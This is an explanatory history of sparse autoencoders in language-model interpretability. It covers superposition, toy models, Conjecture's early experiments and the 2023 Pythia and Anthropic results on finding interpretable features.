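# Sparse autoencoder features: parallel discovery at Anthropic and among independent researchers

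## Sparse autoencoders and the problem they were meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, in order to split that activity into parts a person can understand. In autumn 2023, two teams reported that this worked on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 15 September. Most of that team were independent researchers, and they worked on Pythia, a family of freely downloadable language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed on 4 October, from a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It reported a very similar finding for a tiny model of Anthropic's own. Anthropic's staff had models that nobody outside could examine, the company's computing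 power and engineers, and colleagues with unpublished results on the same problem. The other team had much less of all this and still published first. That raises the question of what inside access contributed to the discovery, and whether it became decisive later, when researchers applied the method to models that people actually use.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model computes a series of lists of numbers, called activations, and uses the last one to predict the next token. An activation of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so researchers often talk about directions in that space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the 512 numbers, and an activation can lie far along it or hardly at all.

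Researchers mostly take activations from two places, the residual stream and the MLP layers. The residual stream connects all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while MLP layers work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and projects the results back into the stream. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons.

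An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. After 25 layers of a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

MLP layers also differ from the residual stream in that each neuron has its own non-linear function, which makes it reasonable to study neurons individually. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to mean anything.

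### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The obvious way to study a neural network is to work out what makes each neuron fire. This works for some neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles. They also found a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They checked whether some subtle shared shape explained this and found that none did. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

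Polysemantic neurons make everything connected to them harder to analyze. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can examine individually. The problem seems to be worse in language models than in image models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

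The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction that represents one property of the text, such as being in Korean. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks use these extra directions to store features, and demonstrated this in very small artificial networks.

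In superposition, feature directions overlap slightly, so one active feature looks like weak activity in many others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from almost all text. For example, Korean and HTTP requests rarely appear in the same sentence, so their features can share neurons with little risk of confusion.

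Polysemanticity, the observation, is easily confused with superposition, a proposed explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes several ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a natural way for a network to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, is to compute (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Its neurons will then respond to both *x* and *y* and look polysemantic, even though the network has plenty of room to represent both numbers. A network might also store some information non-linearly, which no set of directions would capture. According to the essay, superposition still probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity people observe.

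Bricken and colleagues give an even simpler case, with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D. The features never occur together, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron that fires for two features.

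The Anthropic team had spent a good deal of time trying to train language models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. From arguments like this one and their own experiments, they concluded that the neurons would stay polysemantic anyway. That left the option of taking apart a model after training, which anyone with the weights can do, whereas a new training method would have been useful mainly to those who train the models.

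### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition picture is right, every activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by some positive strength. Finding these unknown directions from a large sample of activations is called dictionary learning, or sparse coding. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum. Requiring the sum to have very few terms makes the problem solvable, but finding the sparsest sum exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

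A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximation. It takes in an activation **x**, passes it through one hidden layer, which is usually wider than the activation, and tries to give back the same activation at the other end. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the whole thing comes to three lines:

**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**)

**x̂** = *c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + … + *c*ₕ**f**ₕ

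loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₕ)

The first line is the encoder. The matrix *M* has one row for each of the *h* features, and multiplying it by **x** measures how far the activation lies along each row's direction. The vector **b** adds a learned offset to each measurement, and a negative offset acts as a threshold. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, **c**, is a list of coefficients that measure how strongly each feature is present. If training has gone well, most of them are zero.

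The second line rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, where **f**₁ is the first feature's direction, *c*₁ its coefficient, and so on. The third line is the quantity that training reduces. Its first term penalises lost information by measuring the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Its second term adds up the coefficients, so every feature the network switches on increases the penalty. The researcher chooses α, which sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At α = 0 the network can use hundreds of features for every token without penalty, while at a very large α it minimises the total by switching every feature off and rebuilding nothing.

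Cunningham and colleagues fix every feature direction at length one. Otherwise the network could halve the sparsity penalty by doubling the length of each direction and halving each coefficient, with no gain in sparsity. They also tie the weights, so the rows of *M* serve both to detect a feature and to rebuild it. This halves the memory required and gives each feature a single direction. Bricken and colleagues kept separate matrices for detecting and rebuilding features and first subtracted a learned bias from the activation, but the principle is the same. Both teams had to watch for dead features, which are hidden units that never activate on any text and so explain nothing.

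Researchers train the autoencoder on millions of unlabeled activations and only afterwards work out what meaning, if any, its features have.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how the encoder works and how it fails. Three features have directions of length one, **f**₁, **f**₂ and **f**₃, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. They are in superposition because a plane can hold only two directions at right angles to each other. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The example uses tied weights and an offset **b** of zero.

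Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2, so that **x** = 2**f**₁. The encoder's three measurements are 2, −1 and −1, where the two negative numbers are interference. ReLU sets these to zero, giving (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds 2**f**₁ exactly. Without ReLU, the decoder would have produced 3**f**₁, because −**f**₂ − **f**₃ equals **f**₁.

Now let two features be present at once, each with strength 1, so that **x** = **f**₁ + **f**₂. The first measurement is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the second is the same, and the third is −1. The encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their true strength, because each feature reduces the measurement of the other. The rebuilt activation is half of **x**, and since **x** has length one, the squared error is 0.25. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation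 is zero, so the encoder detects none of them.

So the scheme depends on features being rare enough that few are active together. Features can overlap far less in a space of several hundred dimensions than in a plane, so an SAE there can handle many active features, but too many at once still cause the same kind of problem.

A slower procedure that searched for the best coefficients separately for each activation would get very close to the correct answer of (1, 1, 0) in the second case if α were small. Bricken and colleagues tried several such procedures and decided against them. One reason was scale, since an SAE can learn from billions of activations. The other was that a very powerful search might recover features that the language model cannot use. An SAE has roughly the structure of an MLP layer, so it can probably extract about as much from an activation as the model's own layers can.

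### Scoring features automatically

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered, unlabeled directions, too many for people to inspect by hand. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had published a way to automate this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They designed the method for neurons, but it applies just as well to features. One language model reads passages in which a neuron was active, with the strength of its activation marked at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses only the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of other passages. The score measures how well the predictions match the real values. A perfect match scores 1, and a useless description scores around 0.

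Cunningham and colleagues adapted the method. To score a feature, they recorded its activations on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activation, and it wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to guess the feature's activations on ten more fragments, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The correlation between the guessed and true activations was the feature's automated interpretability score. They used GPT-3.5 for guessing because scoring requires a model's output probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface provided for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

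Applying the method to neurons gave some measure of how bad the original problem was. OpenAI announced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older open model, and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent, had a short description that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

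A high score is weaker evidence than it looks because it reflects only the text that activates a neuron or feature, not its effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which would get the same description whether it was preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the GPT-2 descriptions more strictly, checking whether a neuron fired on all the text its description covered and no other text, and whether changing the neuron had the expected effect. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons produced little or none of the expected effect. The scores are most useful for comparisons, such as between features and neurons in the same layer scored by the same procedure.

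The method was also expensive at first, which affected who could use it. EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models, later estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier techniques, compared with $1,300 with its own open pipeline using the open model Llama 3.1.

### Dictionary learning before 2022

The mathematics is much older than language models and comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They took small patches from ten photographs of natural scenery and looked for a set of basic patterns from which every patch could be built as a weighted sum. They minimised the squared error plus a penalty on spreading activity over many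 patterns. One of the penalties they tried was the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which gives the same form as the SAE loss. The patterns that emerged were localised edges, much like those the brain cells respond to. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they studied the case with more patterns than dimensions, as in superposition.

Two decades later, computer scientists applied sparse coding to word embeddings, in which earlier language software represented each word as a single fixed vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, by Arora, Li and colleagues at Princeton (2016), showed that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses (the garment, the drawn match, the act of fastening), with larger weights for more common senses. Sparse coding approximately recovered these senses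 from a shared set of about 2,000 directions, so that the clothing sense of "tie" was close to "shoe" and "jacket". Bricken and colleagues credit Subramanian and colleagues with using a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings well before anyone tried one on a transformer.

Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, extended dictionary learning to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned a single dictionary for all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer model with public weights, using an iterative solver rather than the autoencoder used in later work. One direction in the dictionary came to represent "left" as a verb, as in leaving a room. At the bottom of the network, it did not distinguish the verb from other uses of the word, but by layer 4 it separated them almost completely. A simple classifier using only this direction's coefficient identified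 the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

It is less clear whether Yun and colleagues had dealt with superposition, because they describe their dictionary as typically having more directions than dimensions, while Bricken and colleagues call it undercomplete, meaning that it had fewer. Either way, the main ingredients had been published by 2021, and none came from research on a production model, the kind a frontier laboratory offers to customers. Facebook's research laboratory took part in the BERT study with Berkeley and New York University, but any university group could have downloaded the model.

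### What inside access consists of

People who work at a frontier laboratory have access to unreleased model weights, the laboratory's computing and engineering resources, and unpublished results along with the colleagues who produced them. An outsider may have some of these but not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Access to the weights is the hardest barrier. An SAE learns from activations, which researchers collect by running the model and recording its internal state. Customers of a production model such as Claude 3 Sonnet can only send and receive text. Outside researchers, however skilled or well funded, can't record its activations unless the developer gives them access.

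Open weights remove the barrier completely for the models they cover, and Pythia includes more than most open releases. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 models through EleutherAI under a licence that permits almost any use. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two versions of each size trained on slightly different copies of a public collection of text. They also released 154 training snapshots of each model and the tools to reconstruct exactly which text it had seen by each one. They chose one detail of the architecture because earlier work suggested that it makes interpretability research easier. They observed that most earlier research on how models develop during training had relied on models or snapshots that were not public.

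The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so researchers can study it on modest equipment. Outsiders can record or alter any activation in a Pythia model and see how the output changes, just as a laboratory's staff can with their own models. But Pythia models are less capable than the ones companies sell, and a finding in the smallest might not hold in a model thousands of times larger.

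Computing and engineering are a lower barrier, because outsiders can buy or borrow them. Cunningham and colleagues could train one SAE in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and a cloud company, CoreWeave, provided the computing for the project. But the cost rises quickly with model size. Bricken and colleagues considered an SAE with 100 features per neuron for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. It would have about 20 billion parameters, more than the largest Pythia model, and would cover only one layer. They thought that training such an SAE could cost more than training the language model had, and that much of the remaining work would be large-scale engineering, which frontier laboratories are good at.

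Unpublished results are the hardest part of this history to trace. People inside a laboratory learn early which ideas work and which have failed, and journals and blogs seldom report the failures. Some of this knowledge also reaches other teams. Bills and colleagues, at OpenAI, thanked Trenton Bricken and Anthropic's interpretability team for discussions and feedback five months before Anthropic's paper came out. Anthropic had in turn discussed its preliminary results with several outside researchers, and it invited them to comment on the paper when it appeared. Such acknowledgements show that people talked but rarely what they learned, so it is difficult to say how independently any team in so small a field worked.

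## From toy models to the first sparse autoencoders, September 2022 to July 2023

In September 2022, superposition was a plausible explanation that, as far as its proponents knew, nobody had clearly demonstrated in a neural network. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so there was nothing to check the explanation against. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented features and trained networks small enough that they could see where each one was represented. Three months later, researchers at another company also used invented features, to test whether a sparse autoencoder finds the directions that represent them.

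### The toy model

Each input to the toy network is a list **x** of *n* numbers, one for each invented feature. A number is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original:

**h** = *W***x**

**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W***x** + **b**)

loss = *I*₁(*x*₁ − *x′*₁)² + … + *I*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *x′*ₙ)²

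Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction that feature *i* gets in the smaller space. The network recovers the features from **h** the way an SAE's encoder does, with **b** as the offset. *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, meaning how much an error in it counts. Importance varies because some features are far more useful to a real network than others. The setup is roughly a sparse autoencoder in reverse, because it packs many sparse numbers into a few dense ones.

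In the main demonstration, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last counted for about a thousandth as much as the first. After training, the length of each feature's column in *W* showed whether the network had stored the feature (near 1) or dropped it (near 0). When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the other 15. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity.

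With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer. At first, it arranged the less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, while the most important features each kept their own dimension. When features were very rare, all the stored ones shared dimensions.

An example with two features and one dimension shows why. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions along that dimension, with *W* = [1, −1] and *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only the first feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, and the ReLU turns the false signal for the second, −*x*₁, into zero. If both are present, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values.

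Suppose that each feature is present with probability *p*, the first has importance 1, the second has importance *I*, no greater than 1, and the offset is zero. Dropping the second feature gives an average loss of *Ip*/3, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Storing both gives an average loss of (1 + *I*)*p*²/6, which is lower whenever *p* is below 2*I*/(1 + *I*). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this threshold is about *p* = 0.18. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the threshold, and Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt changes, which they called phase changes, in the networks they trained.

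With more features, some interference gets past the ReLU. Five features in two dimensions, each absent 90% of the time, form a pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its nearest neighbours, so it overlaps with them by cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the ReLU does not remove positive overlaps. The network learned a slightly negative offset to compensate.

A network that has to recover its features cannot use all the nearly perpendicular directions in its space, which also limits how many features fit. Elhage and colleagues applied a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They found that the number of dimensions, *m*, must grow at least in proportion to *np* log(1/*p*), where *n* is the number of features and *p* is the probability that each is active. For a given *p*, the maximum number of features therefore grows linearly, not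 exponentially, with the number of dimensions. If each feature appears in one input in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the maximum is between six and seven times higher.

The compressed layer in the earlier experiments had no non-linear function, so it had no neurons in the usual sense. In a further experiment, a hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The simplest method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were always present, each neuron responded to a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and when each feature was present one time in 1,000, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. The networks could therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them, and the experiment reproduced the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons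 that researchers had seen in real models.

### Replications and doubts

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over. They were much less sure about the pairs, triangles and pentagons, which they found almost too elegant to be true. Their evidence from real networks was indirect. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons, which fits the theory if the more abstract features found there are rarer.

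Later work gives some reason to distrust the geometry. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, a 2025 post, Roe and Goldstein changed the loss and fit dozens of features, instead of five, into two dimensions, though they spent only about 30 hours on the work and were not confident in it. The split between stored and dropped features has held up better. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found it again in toy networks with 1,000 features. The paper also partly answered a question Elhage and colleagues had left open, how to control the amount of superposition. Adjusting weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights, reliably changed the amount in the toy networks.

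Outsiders could check the original results easily. The Anthropic team released a notebook that reproduces some of the main diagrams and another for the theoretical calculations. In comments printed below the paper, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the University of Tübingen reported that they had reproduced parts of the work. According to Elhage and colleagues, these replications used new code, written from the description in an early draft.

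Some commenters extended the paper's work. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different when other activation functions replaced ReLU. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found a third arrangement, in which the network gives both features nearly the same direction. This happens when both are important and neither is rare. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, worked with Evan Hubinger and one of the paper's authors on ways to train toy networks to be monosemantic, and in some cases they found no loss of performance.

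Unreleased weights and large computers didn't help with this kind of work, because the network with 20 features has only 120 parameters. Insiders and their contacts had only the advantage of seeing the results early.

### Three ways out of superposition

The Anthropic team wanted to list every feature in a model because researchers could then start to make claims about what the model does not do, such as that no feature connected with deception takes part in a given computation. In a model without superposition, this would be the list of neurons. Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to get such a list from models with superposition.

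One approach was to train models that have no superposition. This was easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. The researchers expected a much larger increase in loss in a large language model, because language has a huge number of very rare features, such as knowledge of little-known people. They saw some hope in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of their neurons on each token. Adding neurons to such a model takes less extra computation, so there is less to gain from having features share neurons.

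Another approach was to find the model's feature directions after training, by dictionary learning. This leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot harm performance, but "Toy Models of Superposition" listed four drawbacks. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The features do not correspond to any visible part of the network. Interference pushes a network away from superposition during training, but no longer helps once training is over. Finally, the calculation would be enormous. For a large model, it might start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for a thousand times as many features as neurons, which is a different engineering problem from the ones laboratories were set up to solve.

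The last proposal was to combine the two, by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then applying dictionary learning to what remained. A small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, because training settles at the amount that minimises the loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect.

### Conjecture's test on invented data

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up dictionary learning at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and published their first results in December 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations from a few directions has found the directions that produced them. They and some other researchers they talked to doubted it, because an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the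 wrong directions.

A later post, *Explaining “Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders”*, uses a simple case to show why features can be recovered. Suppose the true features are the three axes of ordinary space and each data point is a combination of two of them. The points then lie on three planes that meet along the axes, so someone who saw only the points could work out the features.

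For their own test, Sharkey and his colleagues chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features. To make each data point, they chose about five of these, gave each a random strength between 0 and 1, and added them up. They made some features more common than others and built in correlations so that the data would be more like real activations. They then trained a one-layer sparse autoencoder on the data without giving it the directions.

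Their measure of success was the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each true direction **f**, one takes its similarity to every learned direction **d** and keeps the highest. The score is the average of these over all *G* true features:

MMCS = (1/*G*) Σ_g max_j cos(**d**_j, **f**_g)

Taking the best match is necessary because an autoencoder can learn the right features in any order. For comparison, 512 random directions in this space would score about 0.2. The measure ignores learned features that are not the best match for anything, so duplicates and useless extras do not lower the score.

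The autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly when its sparsity penalty was between about 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked when the dictionary, the set of learned features, was up to eight times larger than the true set, with only a slow decline in the score. Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the researchers had to tune both settings together. This was partly because they had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of learned features, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each coefficient. Sharkey later called this "pretty silly" and said that, as far as he remembered, Logan Smith had spotted the problem in 2023.

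The researchers concluded that, at least in toy data, no elaborate sparse coding method was needed to find the true feature directions. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that the simple encoder cannot in general accurately infer which features are present in an activation and how strongly, so an autoencoder can learn a good dictionary of directions and still decompose individual activations inaccurately.

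The sparsity penalty also pushes every coefficient below its true value, another error that Sharkey later acknowledged. A commenter on the post gave the example of an autoencoder with one feature that has to reconstruct the number 2. If it outputs *x*, its loss is (2 − *x*)² + *x*, which is lowest at *x* = 1.5.

### Three tests for when the true features are unknown

Nobody can calculate MMCS against the true features of a language model, because those features are unknown. Reconstruction error cannot replace it, since an autoencoder with too small a sparsity penalty can reconstruct activations very well from the wrong directions. Conjecture's researchers therefore looked for other signs that the settings were right, and tested these signs on the toy data first.

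One sign was the number of dead features. On the toy data, hardly any appeared until the dictionary was larger than the true set of features or the penalty was too high. The largest dictionary with no dead features had exactly the right number of features. At that size, the highest penalty that produced no dead features was 0.177, well inside the range that worked.

They also tracked how the losses changed as they raised the penalty. The reconstruction error stayed roughly flat over the range of good settings, then jumped. The sparsity part of the loss also had a flat stretch, then fell to zero as all the features switched off. Recovery was good in the region where both were flat. These flat stretches were a better guide to the penalty than to the dictionary size.

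The remaining test compared separately trained dictionaries with one another. Two dictionaries of the correct size should both contain the true features and so match closely. If one is too small, it will have merged some features or missed the rarer ones, and the match will be worse. If one is the correct size and the other is too large, they should still match, because the extra features don't lower the MMCS. If both are too large, both will contain dead features pointing in arbitrary directions, and the score will fall. A dictionary's agreement with larger ones should therefore peak at the correct size, and on the toy data it did.

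### The estimate of 100,000 features

The researchers then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, which they had trained themselves on Wikipedia. Its residual stream had 256 dimensions and each MLP layer had 1,024 neurons. The results looked so different from the toy results that the researchers could not tell whether they had found the right settings. Even their largest dictionaries, with 102,400 features, had no dead features, and the losses had no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4, so most features in one had no close counterpart in another.

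They suggested several explanations. The dictionaries might still have been too small, or the training too short. Real activations might contain noise, or a real feature might be a spread of directions rather than a single one. The toy data might also have been unrealistic, because it had only twice as many features as dimensions and its directions could be negative, whereas MLP activations are mostly positive.

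If the dictionaries were too small, the layer contained more than 102,400 features. The researchers expressed this as over 400 features per dimension of the residual stream, although they had studied the MLP layer, where it is over 100 per neuron. They called the evidence very weak and tentative. But if the figure was right, they noted, extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training those models, and this made models without superposition look more attractive to them.

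In a retrospective written after both teams had published in autumn 2023, Sharkey regretted giving the number. Many people had read too much into it despite the warnings, and he thought it would have been better to leave out the number or the language model results altogether. By then he strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. He was happier with the decision to publish quickly, and guessed that the post had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

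### The public work of 2023

A commenter from Anthropic had written under the report that the company was already working on very similar methods, but it published nothing on them until October 2023. The public follow-up came from Conjecture's researchers and a small group that tried to replicate their work.

*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge released in April 2023, describes experiments from January and February. The researchers had made the toy data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions. They had also shrunk the language model to a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons per MLP layer, while keeping its six layers. The tests now gave similar results on the toy data and on the model. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which they thought about 600 would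 be easy to label. That is 8 to 16 features per neuron, compared with 100 in the December estimate, which was for a different model.

The slides list 31 of these features, picked at random. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters and another to commas after numbers. The researchers marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, but some of the others also responded to two different things, such as one that responded to both the word "parking" and the token "Im". The researchers had not yet compared the features with neurons or random directions, so the list could not show that the autoencoder had improved on the neurons.

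Conjecture's code was proprietary, but this was only a modest obstacle to replication, because the method was simple, the post described it fully, and Sharkey answered questions from Logan Riggs and Hoagy Cunningham. On 2 June 2023 Riggs and Cunningham, who later co-wrote the September paper on Pythia, announced that they had reproduced the toy experiments, and they released their own code so that others could test and extend it. Two weeks later, in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, they reported the same success with small language models they had trained themselves, which had 32 residual dimensions against 16 in Conjecture's. The features that also appeared in larger dictionaries far outnumbered the dimensions.

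Until then, the researchers had trained all the language models they studied specifically for this work. On 5 July Riggs moved to a public model, Pythia-70M, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. He trained two dictionaries separately on an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons and looked for features that appeared in both. He expected there to be 8,000 to 16,000 features to learn.

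Riggs examined one feature in detail, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with its match in the other dictionary. It responded to dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. He checked this in several ways:

- He deleted words from the text one at a time. Removing an earlier closing dollar sign lowered the feature's activation from 5 to 3.5, while removing irrelevant words hardly changed it.
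- He put every token in the model's vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $". The tokens that lowered the activation most had to do with money, as did the word "sold" in another test.
- He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones. Most were still LaTeX, but one was the dollar sign in a sentence about a $100 billion tariff.
- He subtracted the feature from the model's activations. The change appeared to affect only predictions of tokens related to LaTeX.

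The last check tests the feature's effect on the model's output, which the automated scores do not. Riggs also showed that the feature involved more than one neuron. Depending on the threshold, the number was between 3 and 80, or perhaps several hundred.

The total of 600 is less well supported than the one example. Riggs looked at only the 70 best-matched features in the same pass, for about two minutes each. Poorly matched features tended to look more polysemantic, and most of them were dead. But after training more dictionaries on more data, he added that some poorly matched features were meaningful. Counting matches can therefore miss real features that appear in only one dictionary.

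*AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, published on 17 July, made the comparison with other methods that the April slides had lacked. It applied OpenAI's automated interpretability scores to Pythia-70M, using the residual stream at layer 2 and the MLP at layer 1. In both places the learned features scored higher than every alternative tested. They still did when the researchers removed the learned offsets and used only the directions, which suggests that the advantage came from the directions. The researchers did the work in SERI MATS, a summer training programme for alignment researchers. EleutherAI provided the computing and OpenAI provided GPT-4 credits.

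The result depended on how the researchers calculated the scores. According to *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, the learned features scored higher than the alternatives on the fragments that activated them most and on random fragments, but not when the two kinds were combined. The residual stream seemed to have directions whose activations stay high throughout a fragment. Suppose one stays near 8 in a passage about cricket and near 1 in a passage about cooking. The description "text about cricket" would predict its activation well across both passages, but would not explain how it varies from word to word within either. Such descriptions get high combined scores, which can make an ordinary coordinate of the residual stream look interpretable.

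## The September 2023 result on open Pythia models

By September, Cunningham and colleagues had extended the July comparison to every layer of Pythia-70M. They had also edited features inside a model to see whether its predictions changed as expected, and traced which features in one layer activate a given feature in the next.

### Training the dictionaries

The researchers worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by one of the team, estimates that only 19 million of the smaller model's parameters and 300 million of the larger one's do anything besides converting tokens to vectors and back.

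The researchers ran a model on text from the Pile, the public collection that EleutherAI had used to train Pythia, and saved the activations at one layer. They then trained an autoencoder on 5 to 50 million of these activations, usually in one to three passes. This took less than an hour on one A40, a data-centre graphics processor. They set the number of features as a multiple of the number of dimensions. With a multiple of two, an autoencoder for Pythia-70M has 1,024 features. Because its weights are tied, it has only about 525,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the model.

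The sparsity penalty α was harder to choose. Conjecture's researchers had hoped that flat stretches in the losses would reveal the right value. On Pythia, raising α made the features sparser and the reconstruction worse along a smooth curve, with no bend to suggest a best value. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments. They chose α partly by counting live features, meaning those that fired more than ten times in ten million activations. With a good α, a residual-stream dictionary could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some features began to die.

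### Scores against four alternatives

The first experiment compared the automated interpretability scores of the learned features with those of four other sets of directions:

- the residual stream's own coordinates, which correspond to neurons in an MLP layer
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible
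- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are as far as possible from a normal distribution

PCA used as much data as the autoencoders, but ICA converged slowly, so it was trained on only about 4 million activations. The researchers scored a subset of 150 features per method. In July, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* had described the scoring procedure as "rather expensive".

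In the early layers, the learned features scored far higher than any of the alternatives, though individual scores were still modest. The researchers listed the first five features in one dictionary, from layer 1 of the residual stream (counting from 0). The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so these five were not picked for their scores.

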